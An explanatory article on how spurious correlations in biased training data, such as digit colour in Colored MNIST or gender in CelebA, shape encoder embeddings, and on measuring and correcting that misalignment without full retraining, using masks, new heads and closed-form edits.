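# How spurious correlations shape the embeddings of neural encoders, and whether this can be corrected without retraining

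## Encoders, spurious attributes and biased training data

A neural network that classifies images or text usually has two parts. The encoder, by far the larger, turns an input into a list of numbers called its embedding. The head, normally a single linear layer, uses the embedding to predict a class. Ordinary training fits both parts together. If an irrelevant property of the inputs happens to predict the class in the training data, the network may come to rely on that property, and the embeddings then reflect it. Researchers call such a property a spurious attribute. Whether an attribute is spurious depends on the task. Colour, for example, is a real property of an image but poor evidence of which digit someone wrote.

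The standard controlled example of a spurious correlation is a coloured version of MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits is given its own usual colour, so that nearly all the 3s are red and nearly all the 8s are green, but the task is still to name the digit. In *REPAIR* (2019), an early paper with such a dataset, the network represented mostly colour and did badly on the original uncoloured digits.

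Write x for the image, y for the target class (the digit) and b for the spurious attribute (the colour). The encoder E, with weights θ, maps x to an embedding z = E_θ(x), a vector of d numbers, and the head h maps z to one score per class. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the weights that minimise the average loss over the N training samples:

$$\min_{\theta,\,h}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(h(E_\theta(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

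Here ℓ is a penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The formula does not include the attribute b, so if colour nearly always matches the digit, a network that recognises colours gets almost the same loss as one that recognises shapes. The head works with any embeddings that a linear layer can separate into the right classes, and grouping them by colour works nearly as well as grouping them by digit. The encoder is misaligned when the embeddings of images with the same colour are closer together than those of images with the same digit.

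### Aligned and conflicting samples

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*. A sample is bias-aligned if a rule that looks only at the spurious attribute would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule would get it wrong. A red 3 is bias-aligned; a green 3 is bias-conflicting. The share of bias-aligned samples in the training data is ρ. With C classes, as many colours as classes, and b_y for the usual colour of class y, the coloured digits follow

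$$p(b \mid y) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } b = b_y \\ \dfrac{1-\rho}{C-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Some papers state the bias-conflicting share instead, so their "0.5%" means ρ = 0.995. At that level, the coloured-digit dataset used in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) has 54,751 bias-aligned images and 249 bias-conflicting ones. Ten digits and ten colours make 90 bias-conflicting pairings, so a model has on average fewer than three images of each to learn from.

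A high ρ misleads a network only if the spurious attribute is also easier to learn than the target. Nam and colleagues ran the same experiment in both directions at ρ = 0.99. With the digit as target and colour as the spurious attribute, the network scored 50.34% on test data in which colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.41% for a network trained without the correlation. With the roles reversed, it scored 99.97%, essentially no drop in accuracy. The training curves are consistent with this explanation. When colour is the spurious attribute, the loss on bias-aligned samples quickly drops to near zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting samples rises before it starts to fall.

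### Average, unbiased and worst-group accuracy

A test set with the same correlation as the training set will not expose the problem. Suppose there are only two digits, with 3s usually red and 8s usually green, and 10,000 test images at ρ = 0.99. The accuracies below are invented, but a network that leans heavily on colour would behave something like this:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 3 | 4,950 images, 100% correct | 50 images, 4% correct |
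| Digit 8 | 50 images, 10% correct | 4,950 images, 100% correct |

The network classifies 9,907 images correctly, an average accuracy of 99.07%, but recognises only two of the fifty green 3s. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any cell, here 4%. Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on a test set in which class and spurious attribute are statistically independent. In practice, such a test set has the same number of images in every cell, and the network's accuracy on it would be 53.5%.

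Unbiased accuracy needs some care, because an unbiased test set still contains bias-aligned samples, one in every C:

$$\text{unbiased accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\,A_{\text{aligned}} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{C}\Big)A_{\text{conflicting}}$$

With ten digits, the aligned samples are a tenth of the test set, so they inflate unbiased accuracy only modestly. Nam and colleagues report 28.15% on bias-conflicting digits at ρ = 0.995. Combining this with 100% accuracy on the aligned tenth gives 35.34%, which matches their unbiased figure. With two classes, the aligned samples are half the test set, and a network that uses only the spurious attribute scores 50%. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) therefore leaves out the aligned half when testing on Biased FFHQ, a set of face photographs in which most women are young and most men are old, and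 the task is to predict age group. When Park and colleagues reran that method on the same dataset, its unbiased accuracy was 72.68%, but its accuracy on bias-conflicting faces was 55.55%, not much better than chance.

The gaps are just as wide outside toy examples. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. Park and colleagues measured 97.80% average accuracy and 47.02% worst-group accuracy for a network with standard training. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) reports 90.1% average and 49.7% worst-group accuracy, and *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.5% accuracy on unbiased test data. None of these networks had any correction applied, so a CelebA score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of accuracy was measured.

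### The datasets

Two of the benchmarks, Colored MNIST and BiasedMNIST, are easy to confuse because both add colour to MNIST. Colored MNIST, in the version by Lee and colleagues that Park and colleagues follow, colours the strokes of the digit, with ρ between 0.95 and 0.995. BiasedMNIST, which Bahng and colleagues built for *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019), colours the background. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes its digits as all white. According to the *RC2020 Report* (2021), which reproduces Bahng and colleagues' work, each image gets its digit's usual colour with probability ρ and a different colour otherwise, and the unbiased set has ρ = 0.1, which makes colour independent of the digit because there are ten colours.

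Scores on BiasedMNIST and Colored MNIST are not comparable. At ρ = 0.995, an uncorrected network gets 75.1% unbiased accuracy on BiasedMNIST in the experiments of De Moura Matos and colleagues and 62.36% on Colored MNIST in those of Park and colleagues. Scores also differ between papers that use the same dataset name. On Colored MNIST at the same ρ, Nam and colleagues report 35.34% with a plain fully connected network, whereas Park and colleagues used a convolutional one. On BiasedMNIST at ρ = 0.997, the score is 33.4% in the original paper and 66.1% in the 2026 paper. The optimiser matters as well. At ρ = 0.99, the uncorrected network of Park and colleagues scores 81.73% in their main results but 43.10% in an ablation for which they switched to plain stochastic gradient descent. A corrected network can be safely compared only with the uncorrected network from the same experiment.

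Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as planes, cats and trucks, and its spurious attribute is a type of image damage, such as frost, blur or pixelation. It is much harder than the digits. Nam and colleagues found that an uncorrected network reached 22.72% accuracy at ρ = 0.99, against 80.00% after training on uncorrelated data. Multi-Color MNIST, a less common benchmark, has two spurious attributes because it colours the left and right halves of the background separately.

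Waterbirds is also artificial, but it is built from real photographs. Each image shows a waterbird or landbird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a water or land background. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. The class is the type of bird, and the spurious attribute is the background.

CelebA has 202,599 face photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. A single ρ describes it poorly. Non-blond women count as bias-conflicting, yet there are plenty of them, and the scarce group is blond men, about 1% of the data. This is why Park and colleagues report worst-group accuracy there. (Le and colleagues put blond women at 44% of the data and non-blond women at 14%. Since the other papers describe non-blond women as abundant and most faces as dark-haired, those two figures are probably swapped.)

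ISIC is a medical collection of skin-lesion photographs, and the task is to separate benign from malignant lesions. Le and colleagues used 20,394 images, 17,881 of them benign. Coloured patches stuck to the patient's skin appear in 8,349 of the benign images and none of the malignant ones, so one of the four groups, malignant lesions with patches, is missing from the training data. To measure accuracy on this group, they digitally added patches to malignant images. Their uncorrected network had 86.9% average accuracy and 34.4% worst-group accuracy.

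CivilComments, the only text dataset, contains comments from online discussions. The class is whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether it mentions a sensitive characteristic such as gender. De Moura Matos and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 59.6% for an uncorrected BERT, a widely used language encoder.

### What "without retraining" can mean

The direct remedy is to train again with a better procedure. Nam and colleagues, for instance, train two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased, and give extra weight in the other to the samples that the biased one finds hard. But as Le and colleagues point out, people often discover a spurious correlation only after training, possibly when the model has been in use for a while, and by then starting over is the expensive option. Hence the interest in corrections that keep the network they start from.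 Papers describe several quite different operations as avoiding retraining. From least to most change:

| Operation | What changes | What keeps its trained value |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-form edit | The embedding, through a formula computed once from a set of embeddings (deleting one direction, say) | Every weight in the encoder |
| Learned mask | On/off switches over weights or units | Every weight that stays on |
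| New head | The final linear layer | The whole encoder |
| Fine-tuning after a mask | The values of the surviving weights | Nothing except the switches |
| Full retraining | Everything | Nothing |

Only the closed-form edit needs no training loop. A learned mask leaves the weights unchanged, but its switches still have to be trained. De Moura Matos and colleagues put one switch on each filter of their BiasedMNIST network, which has 240 filters and 531,210 weights. Their settings imply about 100 passes over the training data to train the switches, compared with 80 passes to train the original network at ρ = 0.99, so training far fewer parameters does not obviously save computation. Park and colleagues put a switch on almost every individual weight, or about 1.3 million switches in their Colored MNIST network.

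The operations also differ in the labels they need, which the table does not show. Fitting a new head usually takes a small dataset balanced over all combinations of class and attribute, which requires knowing b for those samples. De Moura Matos and colleagues use the value of b for every training sample in their main experiments. Park and colleagues don't need b, because they train a second, deliberately biased network and treat its mistakes as the bias-conflicting samples. Their correction therefore still requires training a network, even though it does not retrain the original one. Le and colleagues infer groups by clustering the embeddings, which requires neither attribute labels nor a second network.

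Park and colleagues write that their finding lets them debias large pretrained models "without retraining by simple pruning and finetuning". Pruning here means applying a learned mask. By retraining, they mean the common practice of resetting the surviving weights to their initial values after pruning and training from there. They do not count further training from the current values as retraining, and the accuracies in their main results were measured after such fine-tuning. They also make a stronger observation about the mask alone. In a two-dimensional plot of embeddings of unbiased test digits, the points group by digit once the mask is applied, "even without modifying the values of pretrained weights". De Moura Matos and colleagues use "without retraining" only in this strict sense, with the weight values unchanged, and list fine-tuned results on separate lines.

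Two questions remain. The first is which inputs a conventionally trained encoder places near one another when colour stops predicting the digit. The second is which operation in the table is needed to repair that arrangement, since a correction can improve the predictions while the embeddings stay sorted by colour.

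## What it means for embeddings to follow the wrong attribute

Misalignment is hard to detect in the training data. At ρ = 0.99, about 98% of same-class training pairs consist of two bias-aligned images (0.99² ≈ 0.98), which share both digit and colour. An encoder will place the two images in such a pair close together whether it sorts by digit or by colour. A useful definition of misalignment therefore has to refer to data in which digit and colour are independent.

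Let s(z, z′) be the cosine similarity of two embeddings, meaning their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Draw pairs of images from an unbiased test set and take two averages:

$$S_b = \mathbb{E}\big[s(z,z') \mid b=b',\ y\neq y'\big], \qquad S_y = \mathbb{E}\big[s(z,z') \mid y=y',\ b\neq b'\big]$$

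S_b measures the similarity between images that share a color but not a digit, such as a red 3 and a red 8. S_y measures the similarity between images that share a digit but not a color, such as a red 3 and a green 3. The encoder is misaligned when S_b is greater than S_y. Pairs that share both properties or neither are excluded because their similarity doesn't show whether the encoder groups images by color or by digit. Cosine similarity is one of several measures in use, which the next section compares.

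Whether an embedding is misaligned depends on the task, as does whether a correlation is spurious. Suppose a training set contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, point out that the same images and 0/1 labels would work equally well for classifying backgrounds. An encoder that sorts the images by background is misaligned for the bird task but aligned for the background task, and nothing in the training set shows which task is intended.

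### Readable, dominant, used

It is easy to slide from "colour is in the embedding" to "the network uses colour". That inference passes through three separate claims:

- The attribute is readable: a simple classifier, usually a linear one, can predict b from the embedding.
- The attribute dominates the distances: S_b is greater than S_y. This is misalignment.
- The head uses the attribute: changing b while y stays the same changes the class scores.

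A two-dimensional embedding is enough to distinguish them. Let y and b each be −1 or 1, and let the head predict the sign of its score.

| Embedding | Head's score | S_b | S_y | Prediction follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10y, b) | first number | −0.98 | 0.98 | y |
| (y, 10b) | first number | 0.98 | −0.98 | y |
| (10y, b) | first number + 20 × second number | −0.98 | 0.98 | b |

In the top row the attribute can be read perfectly from the embeddings but barely affects the distances between them. In the middle row it dominates the distances, but the head does not use it. In the bottom row the embeddings are well aligned, but the head predicts from b alone, so good alignment does not guarantee good predictions.

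Real networks show the first two patterns. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network with 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Before training, a linear classifier could already read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, although one input in 32 can hardly have dominated the distances between embeddings. After training, the network reported both features perfectly on held-out data. Yet a plot of the embeddings along their two directions of greatest variation showed two clusters, split entirely by the easy feature. The hard feature was still present, but in directions with less variation. Because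 the network reported the hard feature correctly while the easy feature varied freely, the easy feature dominated the embedding without affecting that prediction.

The two features in this experiment were statistically independent. Misalignment is therefore not proof of biased training data, since a simple feature can take up most of the embedding without any spurious correlation. (The comparison with coloured digits is imperfect, because this network had to report the easy feature, whereas nobody asks a digit classifier to name the colour.)

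How much a dominant attribute matters for accuracy depends on the head. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, a different team from the one behind the pruning paper, derive a formula that keeps the two apart. In the usual case, where the minority groups have the highest error, it reads

$$\text{worst-group error} = \Phi\Big(\tfrac12\,a_b\,m_b - \tfrac12\,a_y\,m_y\Big)$$

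Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. m_b is the size of the difference between the mean embeddings of same-class groups with different attributes, and m_y is the size of the difference between classes that share an attribute. The alignments a_b and a_y measure how closely the head's weights line up with each difference. With invented values of a_y = 0.8, m_y = 4 and m_b = 6, the error is about 5% if a_b is 0, because the attribute difference then has no effect. If a_b is 0.3, the error is 24%, and shrinking m_b to 2 lowers it to 10%. A new head can change only the alignments, while a change to the encoder can also change the magnitudes m_b and m_y.

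### A linear example

In the pruning paper, Park and colleagues use a toy problem that can be solved by hand. The class y is −1 or 1, and an input x has D + 1 entries, each also −1 or 1. The first entry, the invariant input, always equals y. Each of the other D entries, the spurious inputs, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, independently of the rest. The probability p is above ½ in the biased training data and equal to ½ in the unbiased test data. For any single spurious input, p corresponds to ρ.

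The encoder is a matrix W, and the embedding is h = Wx. In their appendix, Park and colleagues assume that W is semi-orthogonal. Here that means its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so that WᵀW is the identity matrix. Such a matrix preserves inner products. Every embedding then has length √(D+1), and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is

$$s(h,h') = \frac{x^\top x'}{D+1} = \frac{1}{D+1}\Big(x_1x_1' + \sum_{i=2}^{D+1} x_i x_i'\Big)$$

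For two samples of the same class, the first product is y² = 1. In biased data a spurious input has mean py − (1−p)y = (2p−1)y. The two samples are independent, so each of the remaining D products averages (2p−1)². If one of the samples comes from unbiased data, its spurious inputs have mean 0 and the products average 0 as well. The expected similarities are therefore

$$\text{both biased: } \frac{1+D(2p-1)^2}{D+1} \qquad\qquad \text{one unbiased: } \frac{1}{D+1}$$

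With D = 15 and p = 0.99, these are 0.96 and 0.06. Although all the samples belong to one class, the training samples nearly coincide, and a typical test sample is nearly perpendicular to them.

Now remove spurious inputs one at a time by setting their columns of W to zero, which is what a mask would do. The surviving columns are still perpendicular, so the same formulas hold with a smaller D:

| Spurious inputs left | Both biased | One unbiased | Gap | Share of original gap |
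|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 53% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

Removing twelve of the fifteen spurious inputs leaves four fifths of the gap, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the embedding. That length shrinks with every deletion, and the three remaining spurious inputs still make up three quarters of what is left. The gap closes only when all fifteen are removed. Park and colleagues therefore propose masking every column of W except the first, which is easy here because the example specifies which input is invariant.

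The lemma compares only same-class pairs, so it does not establish misalignment as defined above. We can measure misalignment in the same encoder by treating the spurious inputs together as the attribute b. With fifteen spurious inputs, S_b is 0.88 and S_y is 0.06, so the encoder is badly misaligned. With three left, the values are 0.50 and 0.14, and with one left, both are 0. The encoder is then no longer misaligned in the sense of S_b > S_y, but the lemma's gap is still 0.48, so a correction can remove misalignment without closing that gap.

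Park and colleagues state that the lemma applies only to W as initialised, before training. An encoder that preserves inner products leaves similarities unchanged, so the similarities in the table are those of the raw inputs. Biased samples therefore resemble one another before the encoder has learned anything. Park and colleagues conjecture that training makes the problem worse, but this is not part of the lemma. A real encoder is also non-linear and could in principle undo the resemblance.

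The two formulas hold even if the spurious inputs are not independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not its terms are related. Dependence does change the spread of the similarities. If the fifteen inputs are copies of a single attribute, a training sample and a test sample of the same class have similarity 1 half the time and −0.88 the other half, which again averages 0.06. Digits are closer to this case, since the colour of one stroke pixel determines the colour of all the others.

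### Why training builds in the attribute

The invariant input classifies every sample correctly, so it is not obvious why a trained classifier would put any weight on the others. Park and colleagues answer this for a linear classifier with weight w_inv on the invariant input and w_i on the i-th spurious input. They use the exponential loss, e to the power of −y times the score, which averages over biased data to

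$$L = e^{-w_{\text{inv}}}\prod_{i=1}^{D}\Big(p\,e^{-w_i} + (1-p)\,e^{w_i}\Big)$$

Raising w_inv always lowers this loss, so under gradient descent with very small steps w_inv grows without bound. A spurious weight that starts small and positive levels off at ½ log(p/(1−p)), which is 2.30 at p = 0.99. At that point, raising it further would increase the loss on samples that break the correlation as much as it would reduce the loss on samples that follow it. The ratio of spurious to invariant weight, α = w_i/w_inv, therefore tends to 0, and with unlimited data and time the classifier would stop depending on the spurious inputs.

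"Unlimited time" is doing a lot of work in that sentence. Dividing the growth rate of w_i by that of w_inv gives

$$\frac{dw_i}{dw_{\text{inv}}} = \frac{p\,e^{-w_i}-(1-p)\,e^{w_i}}{p\,e^{-w_i}+(1-p)\,e^{w_i}}$$

which is 2p − 1 while w_i is near zero. At p = 0.6 a spurious weight at first grows a fifth as fast as the invariant one; at p = 0.99 it grows 98% as fast. Once the spurious weights have reached their limit, w_inv grows at the rate e^(−w_inv) times [4p(1−p)]^(D/2). For D = 15 that last factor is 0.74 at p = 0.6 and about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at p = 0.99. The spurious inputs already account for nearly all the labels, and almost no loss is left to push w_inv upwards. Park and colleagues prove that, for training that stops at any fixed time, α stays above c/log t for some positive constant c once p is close enough to 1.

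They also simulated the example with D = 15, training a linear classifier for 500 passes over the data with the more usual cross-entropy loss. As p rose from 0.6 to 0.99, the average weight ratio climbed towards 1. A classifier with a ratio just under 1 weights its sixteen inputs almost equally, so on unbiased data it misclassifies a sample whenever nine or more of the fifteen spurious inputs point to the wrong class, which happens 30% of the time.

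### Simple features come first

Every input in this example is equally easy to use, so the reliance comes purely from correlation and numbers. With images, ease of learning matters as well, as the experiment by Nam and colleagues with colour and digit in swapped roles showed. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give a formula that combines the two. They write each input as a class vector v_c plus an attribute vector v_s plus noise, with the class and attribute vectors perpendicular, and analyse the first training steps of a two-layer network. The contributions of class and attribute to the network's output then grow in proportion to

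$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here n is the number of samples, n_c is the number in class c, and n_{c,s} and n_{c′,s} are the numbers with attribute s in class c and in the other class. For two equal classes at ρ = 0.99, the fractions are 0.50 and 0.49. If the attribute and class vectors are equally long, correlation alone therefore makes the attribute contribute almost as much as the class. An attribute vector twice as long as the class vector contributes nearly four times as much as the class vector.

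On bias-conflicting samples, the attribute pushes the output towards the wrong class, so their outputs soon separate from those of the bias-aligned samples. Yang and colleagues prove that the groups are almost completely separable at this stage if the majority is large enough. They observed the same separation on coloured digits with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Up to the second pass over the data, colour determined the output almost by itself, and clustering the outputs separated the majority from the minority colours and several minority colours from one another. A second theorem shows that slightly later, once the network's initial, nearly linear phase of learning has converged, the class feature's contribution on majority samples is at most roughly √2·R_s/R_c, where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-magnitude ratios of the attribute and the class feature. An attribute that looks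 much the same in every image, as a fixed colour does, has a low R_s, so a class feature as variable as handwriting contributes little to the output.

The theory describes only early training, so it leaves open whether the network learns the class feature later. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a two-layer network for longer, on a problem where the class is harder to compute than the attribute. The class depends on whether two binary inputs differ (exclusive-or, or XOR), so neither input is informative alone. A third input, the spurious attribute, equals the class in a fraction ρ of the samples. At first the weights for both features grow exponentially at similar rates, but the spurious feature has a head start of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. Once the network classifies the bias-aligned samples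 confidently, they produce hardly any gradient, and the XOR feature stops growing. If ρ approaches 1 fast enough as d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on bias-aligned samples and to 0 on bias-conflicting ones, even after training on as many samples as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no spurious correlation.

The outcome was better with a fixed and weaker correlation, though here LaBonte and Muthukumar rely on simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron. In a network with 100 inputs and ten neurons, several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps. The spurious weights shrank from their peak but did not disappear. Some neurons carried XOR and others carried the spurious input, so a mask could remove one and keep the other. In the single-neuron calculation, the XOR weight grows at the rate 2ρ(1−ρ) log(ρ/(1−ρ)), which is 0.40 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.09 at ρ = 0.99. These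 rates do not translate directly into training times, because the initial size of the XOR weight also affects the delay, but they indicate that learning slows sharply as ρ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

More data can help a network learn the intended attribute, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026). The paper treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the corrections needed to recover the labels from it. A more complex rule wins only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds to the description of the rule. Suppose there are two classes and 10,000 samples, and shape predicts the class perfectly. A colour rule needs about 808 bits of corrections at ρ = 0.99 but only 114 at ρ = 0.999, so the shape rule wins only if its description exceeds the colour rule's by less than that amount. Ten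 times as many samples would multiply both figures by ten, which would allow a more complex shape rule to win. The paper also predicts that when the spurious cue is itself complex, a small dataset can keep the network from learning it. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, networks changed which features they used in the predicted order as the amount of data changed.

These papers define "simple" differently. Yang and colleagues mean a low ratio of noise to signal, LaBonte and Muthukumar mean a linear function rather than a quadratic one, and Kasetty and colleagues mean a short description. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists other definitions, including some based on the size and position of a feature in the image. Colour in the digit datasets is simple by most of these definitions, which makes it a convenient test case for the theory and perhaps an unusually favourable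 one. It is much less clear whether gender in CelebA is simple.

There is some experimental evidence that simple features block others. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a procedure that trains a network, extracts the strongest directions of its weight matrices, and trains again with gradient steps that avoid those directions. Repeating this uncovered more diverse features in a test with extreme simplicity bias. The procedure identifies a cause, but it can't correct a frozen encoder because it retrains the network each time.

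### Class collapse

The embeddings of the training images may look much better than those of new images. In neural collapse, which sometimes occurs late in training, all the training embeddings of a class converge on the class mean. With coloured digits at ρ = 0.99, the red 3s make up 99% of their class and would fix the position of its cluster. Training would also pull the few green 3s into that cluster, which a large network can do by memorising each one from incidental details of the handwriting. The training embeddings would then form ten tight clusters sorted by digit, with no trace of colour. A new green 3 lacks the memorised details, so the network would place it among the 8s because of its colour.

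The theory of LaBonte and Muthukumar supports the last step. Under extreme correlation, the scores of bias-conflicting samples concentrate around a value on the wrong side of the decision boundary. This value is about as far from the boundary as the scores of bias-aligned samples are on the right side, so the network confidently misclassifies the bias-conflicting samples. But the theory assumes fresh samples at every training step, so it does not involve memorisation.

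Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether collapse occurs on standard benchmarks. Their starting hypothesis was close to the account above: embeddings collapse onto class means that the majority groups dominate, and the head becomes biased as a result. They measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

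where Σ_W is the covariance of the embeddings around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means themselves, and † marks the pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse would bring the value to 0. The networks were a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) on Waterbirds and CelebA and a BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are spuriously associated with contradiction. On all four, the measure fell during the first few passes and then stayed roughly level. It did not approach 0 even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

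Complete collapse is therefore an unlikely explanation for biased heads on these benchmarks, but a milder form remains possible. The measure averages over all samples, so a small group of memorised bias-conflicting images would barely change it, and a factor of ten still allows a considerable difference between training and held-out embeddings. Hill and colleagues also started from pretrained networks, whereas the coloured-digit experiments usually train small networks from scratch at a higher ρ, and none of these papers measured collapse in that setting.

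## Measuring the geometry on unbiased test data

Take the coloured digits at ρ = 0.995 and an encoder that responds only to colour. Its embeddings form ten clusters, one for each colour. In the training data 99.5% of the red cluster are 3s, so the clusters look like a nearly perfect sorting by digit. On a balanced test set, where red is equally common on all ten digits, only 10% of the red cluster are 3s. For an encoder that responds only to the digit, the figures are the other way round:

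| Encoder responds to | Training data: share with the cluster's main digit / colour | Unbiased data: the same shares |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 99.5% / 100% | 10% / 100% |
| Digit only | 100% / 99.5% | 100% / 10% |

These two encoders differ by only half a percentage point on the training data, but by 90 points on unbiased data.

Scores that pool all the images depend on how many images each group has, but averages over particular groups, such as S_b and S_y, don't. These averages still need images from outside the training set, because a large network may have memorised its few bias-conflicting training images.

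Unbiased test data can be scarce. The Waterbirds test set is already balanced across backgrounds, with 642 waterbirds and 2,255 landbirds on each. The CelebA test split that Le and colleagues describe has about 32,500 faces but only 285 blond men, so a subset with four equal groups would contain at most 1,140 faces.

### Cluster purity

To compute purity, one first clusters the embeddings, usually with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k groups around k centres. Each cluster takes the label that is most common in it, and purity is the share of images whose own label matches. If N_{j,c} is the number of images of class c in cluster j, then

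$$\text{purity by class} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{c} N_{j,c}$$

Purity by attribute uses the values of b in place of the classes.

Purity depends on the number of clusters, k. Suppose the embeddings form ten widely separated colour groups, each containing ten small digit groups. With k = 10, the clusters follow colour, and purity on unbiased data is 100% by colour and 10% by digit. With k = 100, each cluster contains one digit in one colour, so both purities are 100%, although a red 3 still lies much closer to a red 8 than to a green 3. With enough clusters, purity by class can therefore be high even when the embeddings are severely misaligned.

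Le and colleagues measured both purities for a network with standard training that classifies CelebA faces as blond or not blond:

| Clusters (k) | Purity by hair colour | Purity by gender |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.55% | 96.48% |
| 8 | 97.01% | 97.32% |
| 16 | 97.00% | 97.80% |

They conclude that k-means groups the faces well by hair colour and even better by gender, but they clustered training images, in which the two attributes are correlated. According to their appendix, 71,900 of the 74,560 training faces are non-blond men or blond women. Clusters that followed either attribute exactly would therefore be 96.4% pure by the other. Both purity figures at k = 8 are within a percentage point of 96.4%.

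The gap of 0.31 points at k = 8 amounts to about 230 faces. If we assume that non-blond men or blond women set both labels of every cluster, each of the 2,660 bias-conflicting faces matches its cluster on exactly one label. The two purities then imply that about 1,450 of these faces were in clusters that matched their gender and 1,210 in clusters that matched their hair colour, or 54% against 46%. The same calculation gives 63% by gender at k = 4 and 61% at k = 16. These faces therefore tend to group by gender, but they are far from fully sorted by it. This tendency could be stronger on new images, which the network has had no chance to memorise.

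The main text of the paper, however, describes a different mix of faces, one that matches the test split, in which non-blond women are the largest group at 44% (after correcting two figures that appear to be swapped). With that mix, clusters that followed gender exactly would be only 85% pure by hair colour, and clusters that followed hair colour exactly would be 58% pure by gender. Purities of 97% for both attributes would then be real evidence that both are prominent in the embeddings. Le and colleagues don't say which mix they clustered. With either mix, the table doesn't show whether S_b exceeds S_y.

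### Alignment loss

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, measure the distance between images that share a class but not an attribute. Let G and G′ be the images of two such groups, for example the red 3s and the green 3s. The alignment loss is the average distance between their embeddings:

$$A(G,G') = \frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|}\sum_{x\in G}\ \sum_{x'\in G'} \big\|E_\theta(x)-E_\theta(x')\big\|_2$$

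A lower alignment loss means better alignment. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2s(z, z′), so the loss contains much the same information as S_y. Its main gap is that it has no counterpart to S_b. For example, with y and b equal to −1 or 1, the embeddings (10y, b) and (0.1y, b) both have an alignment loss of 2. Only the second is misaligned, since it places images of the same colour but different digits 0.2 apart, compared with 20 in the first.

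Ordinary variation within a class also raises the alignment loss. If the embeddings of all 3s, whatever their colour, scatter around one centre with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, the average distance between a red 3 and a green 3 is about σ√(2d). For σ = 0.1 and d = 512, this distance is 3.2, even though the embeddings don't encode colour. Subtracting the average distance between two red 3s would correct for this.

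The attraction of the alignment loss is a theorem that connects it to group performance. For a class y, let L_wg(y) be the average loss in its worst group, L_avg(y) the average loss over the whole class, and A(y) the largest alignment loss between any two of its groups. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L_{\text{wg}}(y)-L_{\text{avg}}(y)\ \le\ B\,C_1\,A(y)\ +\ \max_{g}\,C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(|\mathcal{G}_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

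B is an upper limit on how much the head's weight matrix can stretch a vector. C_1 limits how fast the loss changes when the class scores change, C_2 is the largest possible loss, |𝒢_y| is the number of groups in the class, and n_g is the number of training images in group g. The first term arises because moving an embedding by a distance r changes the scores by at most B·r and the loss by at most B·C_1·r, so groups that lie close together must have similar losses. The second term allows for the difference between a finite sample and the population.

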